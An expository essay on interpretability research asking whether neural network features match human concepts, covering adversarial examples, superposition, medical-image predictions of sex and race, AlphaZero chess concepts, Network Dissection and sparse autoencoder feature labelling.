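*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of familiar patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attacker could then raise the activation for "whiskers" with changes too small for people to notice. The feature would still match a human concept reasonably well on ordinary pictures.

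Experiments with people also make adversarial examples look less alien. Buckner describes one in which altered pictures misled people who saw them only briefly. In another, people guessed well above chance which labels a network had given to adversarial images. Some of the methods used to make those images produce changes that anyone can see, so the guesses don't show that people can detect the faintest signals.

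### What the newer studies add

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others, and from which a new network could learn nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such cases, which raised the question of how common they were. Since 2025, researchers have mostly shifted from asking which explanation of adversarial examples is right to asking how much each explains.

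Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured this by training four more copies of each network from different random starts. If an altered picture also changes the output of the copies, the attack has probably exploited a pattern in the data that all of them learned. If it affects only the network under attack, the attack has exploited a bug in that network. They also repeated the experiment with mislabelled pictures and confirmed that networks can learn from them. But a sizeable share of the successful attacks exploited bugs when only very small changes were allowed, while attacks with larger changes mostly exploited shared patterns.

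Simple changes to the picture also affect the two kinds of attack differently. The researchers flipped, cropped and slightly rotated pictures and shifted their colours, as they had done during training. Pictures altered by ordinary attacks kept their wrong label about 95% of the time. When the attacks were designed not to affect the other copies, the network went back to the right label about 86% of the time. Crawford and colleagues think that most attacks fall between these two extremes. A successful attack on its own is therefore poor evidence of a hidden feature, particularly when the change is very small.

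A different explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the main one. Features that share units can't all have perpendicular directions, so raising one also raises others slightly. Suppose the direction for "gibbon" has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with each of 100 other directions. An attack that raises each of those features by 0.1 then raises the reading for "gibbon" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, although nothing in the picture resembles a gibbon.

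In that case, all the features could be familiar. The example suggests that a network with only human concepts could still be easy to fool if it stored them too close together, whereas Freiesleben argues that such attacks would be impossible if networks had learned all human concepts and no others. The experiment with mislabelled pictures is better evidence for invisible features than the attacks are, since interference inside one network would not obviously help another network recognise real frogs.

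Gorton and Lewis found that in small models, reducing superposition made the models harder to fool, and making them harder to fool reduced superposition. They also found the second effect in ResNet18, an image classifier. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) combines this result with the older explanation. Adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they have less need to share units. On artificial data, where the researchers knew which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. Superposition and invisible features may therefore both make networks easier to fool.

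### Clever Hans and smart Hans

Clever Hans was a horse in the early twentieth century that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unconscious movements of the people asking the questions. Researchers use his name for networks that succeed by using cues that fail outside their training and test data. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes the opposite situation, in which a network may succeed because it has found a feature that holds up well on new data but that no human has a concept for. He calls this the Actually Smart Hans Problem, since the network can predict something without anyone learning why.

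AlphaFold2, DeepMind's protein-folding network, shows why this might matter. In a 2020 competition, it predicted about two-thirds of the test structures as accurately as experiments could measure them. Boge quotes a staff member at Foldit, an online protein-folding game, who says that AlphaFold improved prediction without directly improving our understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure. AlphaFold's good predictions leave open whether it uses unfamiliar features.

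Boge is reluctant to say that networks have concepts at all. He proposes that they develop "functional concept proxies", which do the same job as a concept in some tasks but not in others. A classifier might have a feature that functions like the concept "dog" when it sorts photographs. Someone with the concept also knows how dogs relate to legs, fur and ears, and can use this knowledge on new kinds of problems. The classifier's feature may lack those links and so match the human concept only over a limited range of cases.

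A proxy can also work in tasks where human concepts fail, which is how Boge's account allows for a smart Hans. A smart Hans and a Clever Hans can look the same, because both give the right answer while nobody can say how they reach it. Testing the network on data from other sources helps tell them apart, since accidental cues often disappear when the cameras, hospitals or patients change.

### Sex in photographs of the retina

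In some medical images, the signal may be plainly visible but unknown to doctors. A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye, including the blood vessels, the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and the fovea (the centre of sharp vision). In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could tell a person's sex from such photographs with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97. The AUC is the probability that the network correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of photographs, one of a woman and one of a man. Guessing gives 0.5.

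Two years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in a letter to a journal that nobody had replicated the figure. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) reported an AUC of 0.93 with photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. The review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* lists the network's accuracy as 86.5% on that data and 78.6% on photographs from another source.

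The drop could mean that the network had partly relied on accidental patterns in the UK Biobank data, but a difference in health probably explains some of it, because the outside photographs came from an eye hospital. Korot and colleagues found that accuracy there was 85.4% for healthy eyes and 69.4% for eyes with disease at the fovea, which suggests that the network used that part of the retina. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, used 135,667 photographs from a mixed group of patients and got an AUC of 0.80. The signal therefore appears in several collections, but it is weaker outside healthy volunteers.

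The comparison with people is based mainly on what clinicians knew. Korot and colleagues write that clinicians were unaware of distinct differences between male and female retinas. But clinicians normally know a patient's sex, so they had no reason to look for such differences. Their being unaware of the differences therefore doesn't show that they are too faint to see.

Researchers in Japan had meanwhile looked for differences between men's and women's eyes that people could measure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a simple statistical formula that predicts sex from known quantities, such as the angles of the blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colours around it. Its AUC for young adults was 0.779. The women's photographs had stronger green and blue, their optic discs were more oval, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the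 fovea.

All of these are ordinary human concepts. They may account for much of what the networks detect, but subtracting 0.779 from 0.93 doesn't show how much, because the studies looked at different people. The gap might come from cues that nobody has described, or just from measuring the known ones more precisely.

People may not be able to learn to see cues that researchers can measure. A formula can add up ten slight differences in a photograph that a doctor couldn't weigh by eye. To show that people can learn the pattern, researchers would have to train them on some photographs and test them on others, preferably from another hospital. If people still failed, the next step would be to exaggerate the proposed differences in the photographs, to find out whether people had trouble seeing them or combining them.

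### Race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays from other sources, the networks' AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99. Clinical experts often can't tell a patient's race from the same images, so a network that detects race might treat groups of patients differently without any doctor noticing.

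Self-reported race is a social category, so a single mark on an X-ray is unlikely to correspond to it. The networks more likely used something that differs on average between the groups. Gichoya and colleagues tested several candidates by checking how well each predicted race without the images. Body-mass index had an AUC of 0.55. The pattern of diseases had an AUC of 0.61, as did tissue density for breast X-rays. None comes close to the networks' results, though many weak cues combined could do better than any one alone.

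The researchers also removed parts of the images to find where the signal was. The networks still worked on separate regions of the body, and they still worked after the researchers removed the brightest areas, which reduces the information about bone density. They even worked when a filter left only the finest detail and radiologists could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray. In those images, at least, the networks used something that people don't see. But this doesn't show that the signal is equally hidden in the full X-ray, where the networks may have had easier cues.

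The networks may also be reacting to how the X-rays were made. If hospitals use portable machines more often for one group of patients, or process their images differently, a network can learn those differences and score well without detecting anything about the patients' bodies. Testing at another hospital doesn't rule this out if it has the same practices. A 2024 study by William Lotter found that such technical factors influence the recognition of race in chest X-rays, and that correcting for them narrowed the gap between groups in a network's missed diagnoses. This makes a clever Hans more plausible for part of the result, but doesn't show that technical factors explain all of it.

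A feature linked with race in a network that reads medical images might match a concept that radiographers use every day, such as the type of machine or the contrast setting. The link with race would still need explaining, and a hospital's records might help more with that than the network's activations.

The retinal and X-ray networks also learned from labels that people supplied. "Female" and "Black" are human concepts, as is gender in word vectors. People do not know what evidence in the images the networks use to predict these labels, and none of these studies identifies the internal features that represent it.

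### Chess concepts for grandmasters

The chess program AlphaZero is a better test of teaching because researchers did look inside the network. In the earlier study, McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, began with concepts that players already had. They gave the network many positions, used a conventional chess program to calculate properties such as which side had more material, and tested whether they could calculate the same properties from the network's activations with a simple formula. They repeated this for different layers and stages of training to find where and when each concept appeared.

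In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; journal version 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues started from AlphaZero's play instead of a list of human concepts. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations when it chooses a move. The researchers compared the activations for the continuation it preferred with those for continuations it rejected, and looked for a direction that consistently separated the two.

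For example, suppose the preferred continuations in two positions give the activations (4, 1) and (5, 3), and the rejected ones give (1, 1) and (2, 4). The differences are (3, 0) and (3, −1). Along the direction (1, 0), the preferred continuation is higher by 3 in both positions, so this direction could represent something AlphaZero's choices depend on. Along (0, 1), the preferred continuation is equal to the rejected one in the first position and lower by 1 in the second.

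Most directions found in this way might be useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that were strong examples of the concept, then checked whether its moves in other positions became more like AlphaZero's. The second tested for novelty by comparing activations from human games with those from AlphaZero's own games. For example, suppose activations have three coordinates, and those from human games vary almost entirely along the first two, while those from AlphaZero's games also vary along the third. A direction close to the third coordinate then probably stands for something that rarely matters in human play.

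Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions chosen to illustrate the concepts, without help. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new positions based on the same concepts, and all four did better than they had the first time. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may hold knowledge that is beyond what people know but "not beyond human grasp".

With only four players, it is hard to tell whether any improvement came from learning a particular concept, getting used to AlphaZero's style, or practice. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero solutions before solving the same final positions would help settle this. The novelty filter also compares only games, so it would count an idea as new even if grandmasters knew it but seldom played it because they considered it too risky.

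The conclusion also applies only to concepts that passed the filters. Schut and colleagues discarded directions that another network couldn't learn from examples, so the grandmasters never saw the concepts they were most likely to fail to learn. The grandmasters' success shows that people can learn some features outside existing chess knowledge, but not that they can learn all of AlphaZero's features.

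Moreover, the players learned from examples rather than a definition. A grandmaster who finds the right move in a new position is using the concept. But Freiesleben's definition of a human concept also requires communication, so the grandmaster would have to explain the idea well enough for another player to use it.

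## How closely labelled features fit human concepts

The grandmasters learned AlphaZero's ideas from example positions and had no names for them. In most research on features, by contrast, researchers name a unit or a direction, such as "train" or "begins with b", and then treat the name as a description of what the network encodes. Studies that measure how well these names match what the network encodes have mostly found only a loose match.

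### Units scored against English words

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured how closely single units in image classifiers match human concepts. They built a dataset called Broden from several collections of pictures in which people had outlined and named what they saw. It has labels for 584 kinds of object, 468 kinds of scene and 234 parts of objects, along with materials, textures and 11 colours. They merged the labels so that each corresponds to an English word.

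A unit in this kind of network produces a map of activations across the whole picture. For each unit, Bau and colleagues found the level that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, and highlighted the regions above that level. They then compared the highlighted regions with the outlines for each label, using a score called intersection over union:

IoU = area that the unit and the label share / area that at least one of them covers

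Suppose a unit highlights 100 pixels and trains cover 100 pixels. If the two areas share 46 pixels, they cover 154 in total, and the score is 46/154, or 0.30. If they share only 8, the score is 8/192, or 0.042. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04.

Freiesleben finds this threshold surprisingly low. In the example, more than nine-tenths of the area highlighted by a unit just above it lies outside the trains. He adds that even the best examples reach only about 0.30. On the project's website, Bau and colleagues show ten units from ResNet, one of the classifiers. These units, for houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes, have scores from 0.087 to 0.293.

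He also says, not quite fairly, that the threshold is unexplained. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of the networks stable. That is a good reason to use 0.04 for comparing networks, but it doesn't show that a unit just above 0.04 matches the concept "train".

The method keeps some scores low. If a concept fills 5% of the area of the pictures, a unit that highlights only 0.5% can't score more than about 0.10, even if every highlighted pixel is correct. Random highlighting would score far below the 0.04 threshold. For example, a unit that highlighted 0.5% of the area at random would score about 0.0025 for a concept that also fills 0.5%. Passing the threshold therefore shows little more than that a unit and a concept are related.

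Bau and colleagues also showed raters 15 pictures with a unit's strongest regions highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of them. For the units that people could interpret in the last such layer of AlexNet, another classifier, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns found there. One unit's automatic label was "crosswalk", while a person had written "horizontal lines". Both labels fit the highlighted patches, but only "horizontal lines" would also fit a picture of window blinds.

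Randomly rotating the activations of AlexNet's 256 units doesn't affect what the network can do, since the next layer can undo the rotation. But it reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%. The original units therefore fit human words much better than random directions do, so training had favoured them in some way.

### What happens when researchers remove the units

Overlap depends only on when a unit is active. For a unit to represent a concept, Freiesleben also requires that removing the unit should remove the concept's role in the output. He cites a 2018 follow-up study in which removing a unit hardly changed overall accuracy but reduced accuracy on individual classes by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case.

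A later paper from the same group, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), tested a scene classifier by removing groups of units chosen for their importance to one class. The intact network could tell ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the 4 most important of the 512 units in one layer reduced this to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all scene classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

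This answers part of Freiesleben's criticism. The units do matter for particular classes, which an average over single removals can hide. But it took 20 units to remove "ski resort", so no single unit had the role of that concept. The test also measured the units' importance for scenes, whereas their labels name objects and parts of objects. To confirm a label such as "snow", researchers would have to show that removing the unit affects snowy scenes but not similar scenes without snow.

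### More features than units

Freiesleben points out that up to 37 units in ResNet count as detectors for "airplane", while about three-quarters of Broden's concepts have no detector. If concepts don't match units one to one, they might match directions that combine several units. Superposition explains how there could be more such directions than units.

Suppose that a layer has two units and needs to represent three features:

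- cat face = (1, 0)
- car front = (−0.5, 0.87)
- bridge = (−0.5, −0.87)

The three directions are 120 degrees apart. A picture with only a car front gives the activations (−0.5, 0.87). Their dot product with the car-front direction is 1, and with each of the other two directions it is −0.5. If the next layer turns negative numbers into zero, only the car-front value remains. The same works for the other two features, so two units can represent three features.

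Features interfere with each other when they occur together. The vectors for a cat face and a car front add up to (0.5, 0.87), whose dot product is 0.5 with each of their directions and −1 with the bridge's direction. The next layer still detects the right two features, but at half their strength. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely active at the same time, and any given picture or text lacks most of the things it could contain.

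Neither unit matches a concept in this example. The first is positive for cats and negative for the other two, and the second does not respond to cats. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements when features are rare enough.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It has two steps. The encoder calculates a strength for every dictionary entry, using a weighted sum followed by the ReLU function:

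a = ReLU(W_enc · (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

Here x is the activation vector, a is the list of strengths, W_enc is a grid of weights, and b_pre and b_enc are adjustable constants. The decoder then multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results, plus another constant, to get a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ · (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises using many entries or using them strongly. A larger λ makes the description sparser. Another common design, Top-K, has no penalty. It keeps the k highest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

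If the dictionary contains the three directions from the example, the autoencoder can represent a car front as entry 2 with strength 1, which gives zero error and a penalty of λ. The autoencoder isn't given labels for its entries. A researcher or a language model writes the label for entry 2 after looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

The penalty can also produce entries that are not features of the network. A picture with a cat face and a car front needs two entries of strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A fourth entry pointing at (0.5, 0.87) would describe the same picture for a penalty of λ. If that combination is common enough, training will favour an entry for "cat face with car front", even if the network treats the two separately. Similarly, three colours and three shapes require six entries, but a larger dictionary could have nine, one for each coloured shape, with only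 one active at a time.

A bigger dictionary is therefore not simply more complete. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports that the largest autoencoder Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million entries, which Anthropic thought was orders of magnitude too few for a complete set. Nobody has precisely defined what would make a set complete.

### Tokens that begin with b

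Most labels are vague, which makes it hard to say whether an entry fits. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, chose a precise concept, the first letter of a token. They used 168,964 tokens and 36 autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Pairing each autoencoder with each of the 26 letters gave 936 pairs. For each pair, they found the entry that was active on the fewest tokens while still covering 70% of those that begin with the letter.

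No entry matched its letter exactly, and only 5% of the pairs came close. In 55% of the pairs, the entry was active on nearly all of the letter's tokens and many others. Typically it was active on 97% of the letter's tokens, but on 2.7 times as many tokens in total as begin with the letter.

The extra tokens followed a pattern. The entry for b was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". Across the letters, the entries were active on 25% to 90% of the tokens with the letter in second place only, compared with 3% to 27% of those with it in neither of the first two places. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders had learned something like "the letter near the start".

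Even that description is rough. The researchers tried four simple rules, including "contains the letter" and "has the letter among the first three", as well as rules written by a language model. They scored each rule with F1, which is twice the number of tokens that the rule accepts and the entry is also active on, divided by the sum of the number the rule accepts and the number the entry is active on. Over the whole vocabulary, these rules scored between 0.55 and 0.65, where a perfect rule would score 1.

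The same rules can look excellent in a smaller test. One rule for b scored 0.93 on a sample of new tokens and 0.55 on the full vocabulary. Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that an entry is active on 1,000 of 100,000 tokens, and that a rule accepts 900 of those and 1.5% of all the others:

| Test | Entry active | Rule accepts | Both | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 active and 1,000 other tokens | 1,000 | 915 | 900 | 0.94 |
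| Whole vocabulary | 1,000 | 2,385 | 900 | 0.53 |

The rule is equally good in both rows, but the balanced sample contains so few of the other tokens that wrongly accepting 1.5% of them hardly matters.

Even when Zhang and colleagues picked the entry with the best F1 for each letter, only 5% of the pairs came close to a match. The entry was the same as before in 63% of the pairs. Near-matches were more common with Top-K autoencoders (9% of pairs) than with the type that uses a penalty (2%).

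A probe could correctly read the first letter of many tokens that the entries missed, so the poor fit doesn't mean that the language model lacks the concept of a first letter. Some of the misses, though, seem partly due to the model. The entry for b misses Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-", and Zhang and colleagues found that the model encodes the first letter of those verbs only weakly.

### When one entry takes over from another

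In absorption, an entry such as the one for "elephant" is active in place of the one for "begins with e". The first entry's concept need not lie inside the second's, though researchers usually assume it does. In one autoencoder, the entry for "begins with s" was inactive on 682 tokens that begin with s, and a single other entry was active in its place on 306 of them. That entry was for the letters "st" anywhere in a token, as in "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens it was active on began with s.

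"The letter s near the start" and "st anywhere" overlap, but neither contains the other. Zhang and colleagues found 7,067 entries that took over from a letter's entry in this way, and none was contained in the entry it replaced. An apparent exception to a human category can therefore be the border between two categories that don't quite match human ones.

Unlike human categories, the entries also do not nest neatly. Every token that begins with "tw" begins with "t", but the entry that best covered "tw" was the one for w, because w is also near the start of those tokens. The narrower entry lay inside the broader one in only 0.8% of 58,104 nested pairs. Weekdays had their own entries, but these often lay outside the entry for time.

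### Features of the network or of the autoencoder

If the boundary of an entry reflects the network, another autoencoder trained on the same activations should find much the same boundary. But Barez and colleagues list among the known failures of sparse autoencoders that their features vary with the random starting point. The boundary also depends on the autoencoder's settings. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of a broad and a narrow concept across autoencoders that allowed more and more entries to be active at once. The probability that the broad entry was active along with the narrow one rose from 0.41 to 0.91 to 0.99. The language model was the same throughout, so its own features can't explain the change.

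An autoencoder's entries can differ between runs even when the features they describe are the same. For example, an autoencoder can describe the circle of weekdays with entries at different points around it, and in a second run the entries might fall at other points on the same circle. A single entry is therefore a poor unit for counting how many features match human concepts.

Changing the network's activations is a more direct test. Anthropic raised an entry labelled "transit infrastructure" to five times its highest normal value, and Claude's advice on getting to a shop down the street changed from walking to walking across a bridge. This shows that the entry affects the output, but the result would fit the label "bridges" just as well, and it doesn't show what the entry does at its normal strengths.

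*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* repeated Anthropic's main experiments with publicly available autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, using Freiesleben's two conditions as its standard. It confirmed that entries with sensible labels exist and that changing them can steer the output. But the steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, and entries on similar themes were hard to tell apart. The experiments used a different model from Anthropic's, so they can't show that Anthropic's examples were wrong, but they suggest that such examples don't generalise well.

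Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues with artificial languages, whose rules the researchers knew in advance. In these experiments, a feature could track an understandable property of the text but have little effect on the model's computation.

### Why familiar names turn up so often

Most searches begin with a human category. A probe needs examples that people have labelled. To find a direction for refusal, researchers need requests that a model refused and others that it answered. A unit compared against Broden could only be labelled with an English word, and Bau and colleagues warned that a unit would score poorly if it matched an ordinary concept missing from their collection.

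Sparse autoencoders learn their entries without predefined categories, but the entries are then labelled in human language. Because there are millions of them, a second language model usually writes the labels. It reads passages that activate an entry, describes what they have in common, and uses the description to predict the entry's activation on other passages. An entry the model can't describe gets a low score on this test, and researchers tend to regard it as a failure of the autoencoder rather than a finding.

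Suppose a network has 1,000 features, of which 300 match concepts that people have words for. A labelling method finds a plausible label for 90% of those 300 and for 20% of the other 700. The published list then contains 270 good matches and 140 poor ones. About 66% of the features on the list match human concepts, compared with 30% in the network.

Networks could encode information in a huge number of ways, yet nearly everything researchers find inside them looks familiar. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large universe. Their explanation is that researchers mostly use their methods to look for familiar things. That focus makes the published record weak evidence that strange features are rare, though it doesn't give us reason to think they are common.

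A random sample would be more informative. Zhang and colleagues took a small one of 150 entries and had a language model write rules describing when each was active. It produced a rule for 79% of them, but only 26% of the 150 entries had a rule that also worked on new tokens, meaning that it averaged at least 75% correct across active and inactive tokens. The rest may be artefacts of the autoencoder, ordinary concepts that the language model failed to recognise, or something for which people have no concept, and the test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

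Someone examining a unit may fail to recognise the concept it tracks. For example, if a unit tracks the entropy of a gas, it becomes more active when the gas gets warmer, but also when two gases mix at the same temperature. Someone who has never studied thermodynamics would naturally conclude that the unit combines two unrelated features, although physicists have a single concept for both. Zhang and colleagues cite Cammarata, who argued in 2026 that units which seem to mix concepts often detect one coherent pattern.

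Some internal quantities may also make sense only as part of a calculation. A network can multiply x by y by computing (x + y)² and (x − y)², subtracting the second from the first and dividing by four. For 3 and 2, that gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. A unit for x + y is active when either number is large, so the inputs that activate it would look like a confused mixture to anyone who didn't know the unit was a step in this calculation.

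This counts against the idea that we could understand a network by listing and labelling all its features. The list would be complete only if every step of the computation had its own direction and a meaning that people could grasp separately. Neither the linear representation hypothesis nor superposition implies that every step has such a meaning. Some knowledge may not even have a direction. AlphaZero may choose one move over another because of a search through thousands of continuations, and then no single activation need represent the reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the word "tacit" for such knowledge, where a system acts in accordance with a rule that is not written down anywhere inside it.

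### Finding a feature before naming it

Pierucci and colleagues propose to reverse the usual order. Researchers would first locate a pattern in the activations that recurs across many inputs, then change it and measure the effects, and only afterwards ask what it means. They call a feature for which no adequate human concept exists a xeno-representation. A candidate has to meet three conditions:

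- Researchers can reliably find the same pattern again.
- Changing it has specific, repeatable effects on the computation or the output.
- Attempts to describe it give weak or inconsistent results, although the pattern itself is stable.

The measured effect can be as odd as the feature. In one of their examples, it is a change in how often the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter a. As controls, they ask researchers to check that a random change of the same size doesn't have the same effect, and to look for candidates in one set of data and test them in another, because a search through enough patterns and effects will always find a striking coincidence.

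The first two conditions are good practice for any feature, named or not. The third is harder to use because a mixture of familiar features would also meet it. An autoencoder entry that combined bridges, apologies and French spelling could be stable, have repeatable effects and get a different label from everyone who looked at it. To rule out such a mixture, researchers would have to show that no small set of known features predicts both when the pattern is active and what it does.

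Pierucci and colleagues accept that a candidate may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation, as InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors did. Their own examples are thought experiments, such as a single feature that activates on a deceptive promise, a surprising cadence in music and an exception that changes the meaning of a law.

### The counting argument

Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect human descriptions to fall short. They treat a property as any set of internal states, so a network with N possible states has 2^N properties. A network with three states, for example, has 2³ = 8, one for each way of choosing which states to include.

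The number of possible properties grows extremely quickly with the number of units. Ten units that are each either on or off have 1,024 joint states and therefore 2^1024 properties, a number with 309 digits. An alphabet of 30 characters allows only about 10^148 different texts of up to 100 characters. Even if each text described a different property, the texts would cover fewer than one in 10^160 of the 2^1024 properties.

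If a network had infinitely many states, some properties would have no finite description. All possible descriptions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each can be paired with a different state. We can then define a property that includes each of these states exactly when the description paired with it leaves that state out. This property differs from every description in at least one state, so none of them describes it. This is the idea behind Cantor's theorem, which the paper uses. Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many states. Every property of these states therefore has a description, but it may be far too long to write down.

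The argument is valid, but it doesn't depend on training. It applies to ten light switches and to a network with random weights. It would also apply to a network that used only two features, royalty and gender, because the plane containing its activations still has more subsets than there are descriptions. Counting possible features therefore can't show that any trained network uses a feature outside human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues also say that most of these subsets are arbitrary and that experiments are needed to find which ones a model uses.

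A further problem is that a trained network is itself finite. For any direction in it, one can write "the states whose dot product with this list of numbers exceeds 0.5", and the paper counts a sentence like this as a finite description. By that standard, a feature that a real network encodes along a direction always has a description, usually one much shorter than the network's list of weights. A network would be least able to compute the properties that nobody could describe.

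People may still not understand such a description. A list of 4,000 numbers identifies a direction exactly, but a reader can't learn from it what the direction responds to. Pierucci and colleagues themselves distinguish between designating a feature and interpreting it. Their case for unfamiliar features depends on that distinction, and counting sets adds little support.

### New words and translated activations

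If a stable, useful feature has no name, researchers could give it one. Zhang and colleagues cite Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, who argued in 2025 that machines have concepts human vocabulary cannot name, and that we can't understand AI with the words we already have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining new words for those concepts.

People can have a concept without having a word for it. Russian has separate basic words for lighter blue, "goluboy", and darker blue, "siniy", while English uses "blue" for both. English speakers can still tell the shades apart and say which they mean. A new word for a feature people can already recognise would just make it easier to talk about. If they can't yet recognise the feature, the word would be only a tag, like the number of an autoencoder entry, until they learned to apply it. Researchers could test whether people have learned the word by giving them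 examples of what it applies to and checking whether they then agree with each other, and with the network, about new cases. If they do, the word expresses a human concept by Freiesleben's definition.

Other researchers try to translate activations into existing language. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation vector into a written description, and a second part rebuilds the vector from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the more information the description has preserved. If the match is imperfect, the missing information may be impossible to put into words, or the description may just have left it out. Even a close match doesn't prove that a reader would understand what the activation represents, since a long list of examples might allow the vector to be rebuilt without telling the reader what they have in common.

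Pierucci and colleagues describe 2026 work in which Gurnee and colleagues use a method called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens picks out patterns of activation that make particular words more likely later in the model's text. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these patterns J-space and describe it as a kind of global workspace, a part of the model's activity that can influence what the model reports.

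J-space covers only part of what goes on inside a model, and one would look for features without names in the rest. The lens identifies a pattern by the words it promotes, so, like Broden, it can't return anything that has no word. A pattern that makes "bridge" more likely might stand for bridges, or for some broader distinction that happens to favour that word in the texts tested. As with the letter b, telling these apart requires finding all the cases in which the pattern is active, including those that the word doesn't cover.
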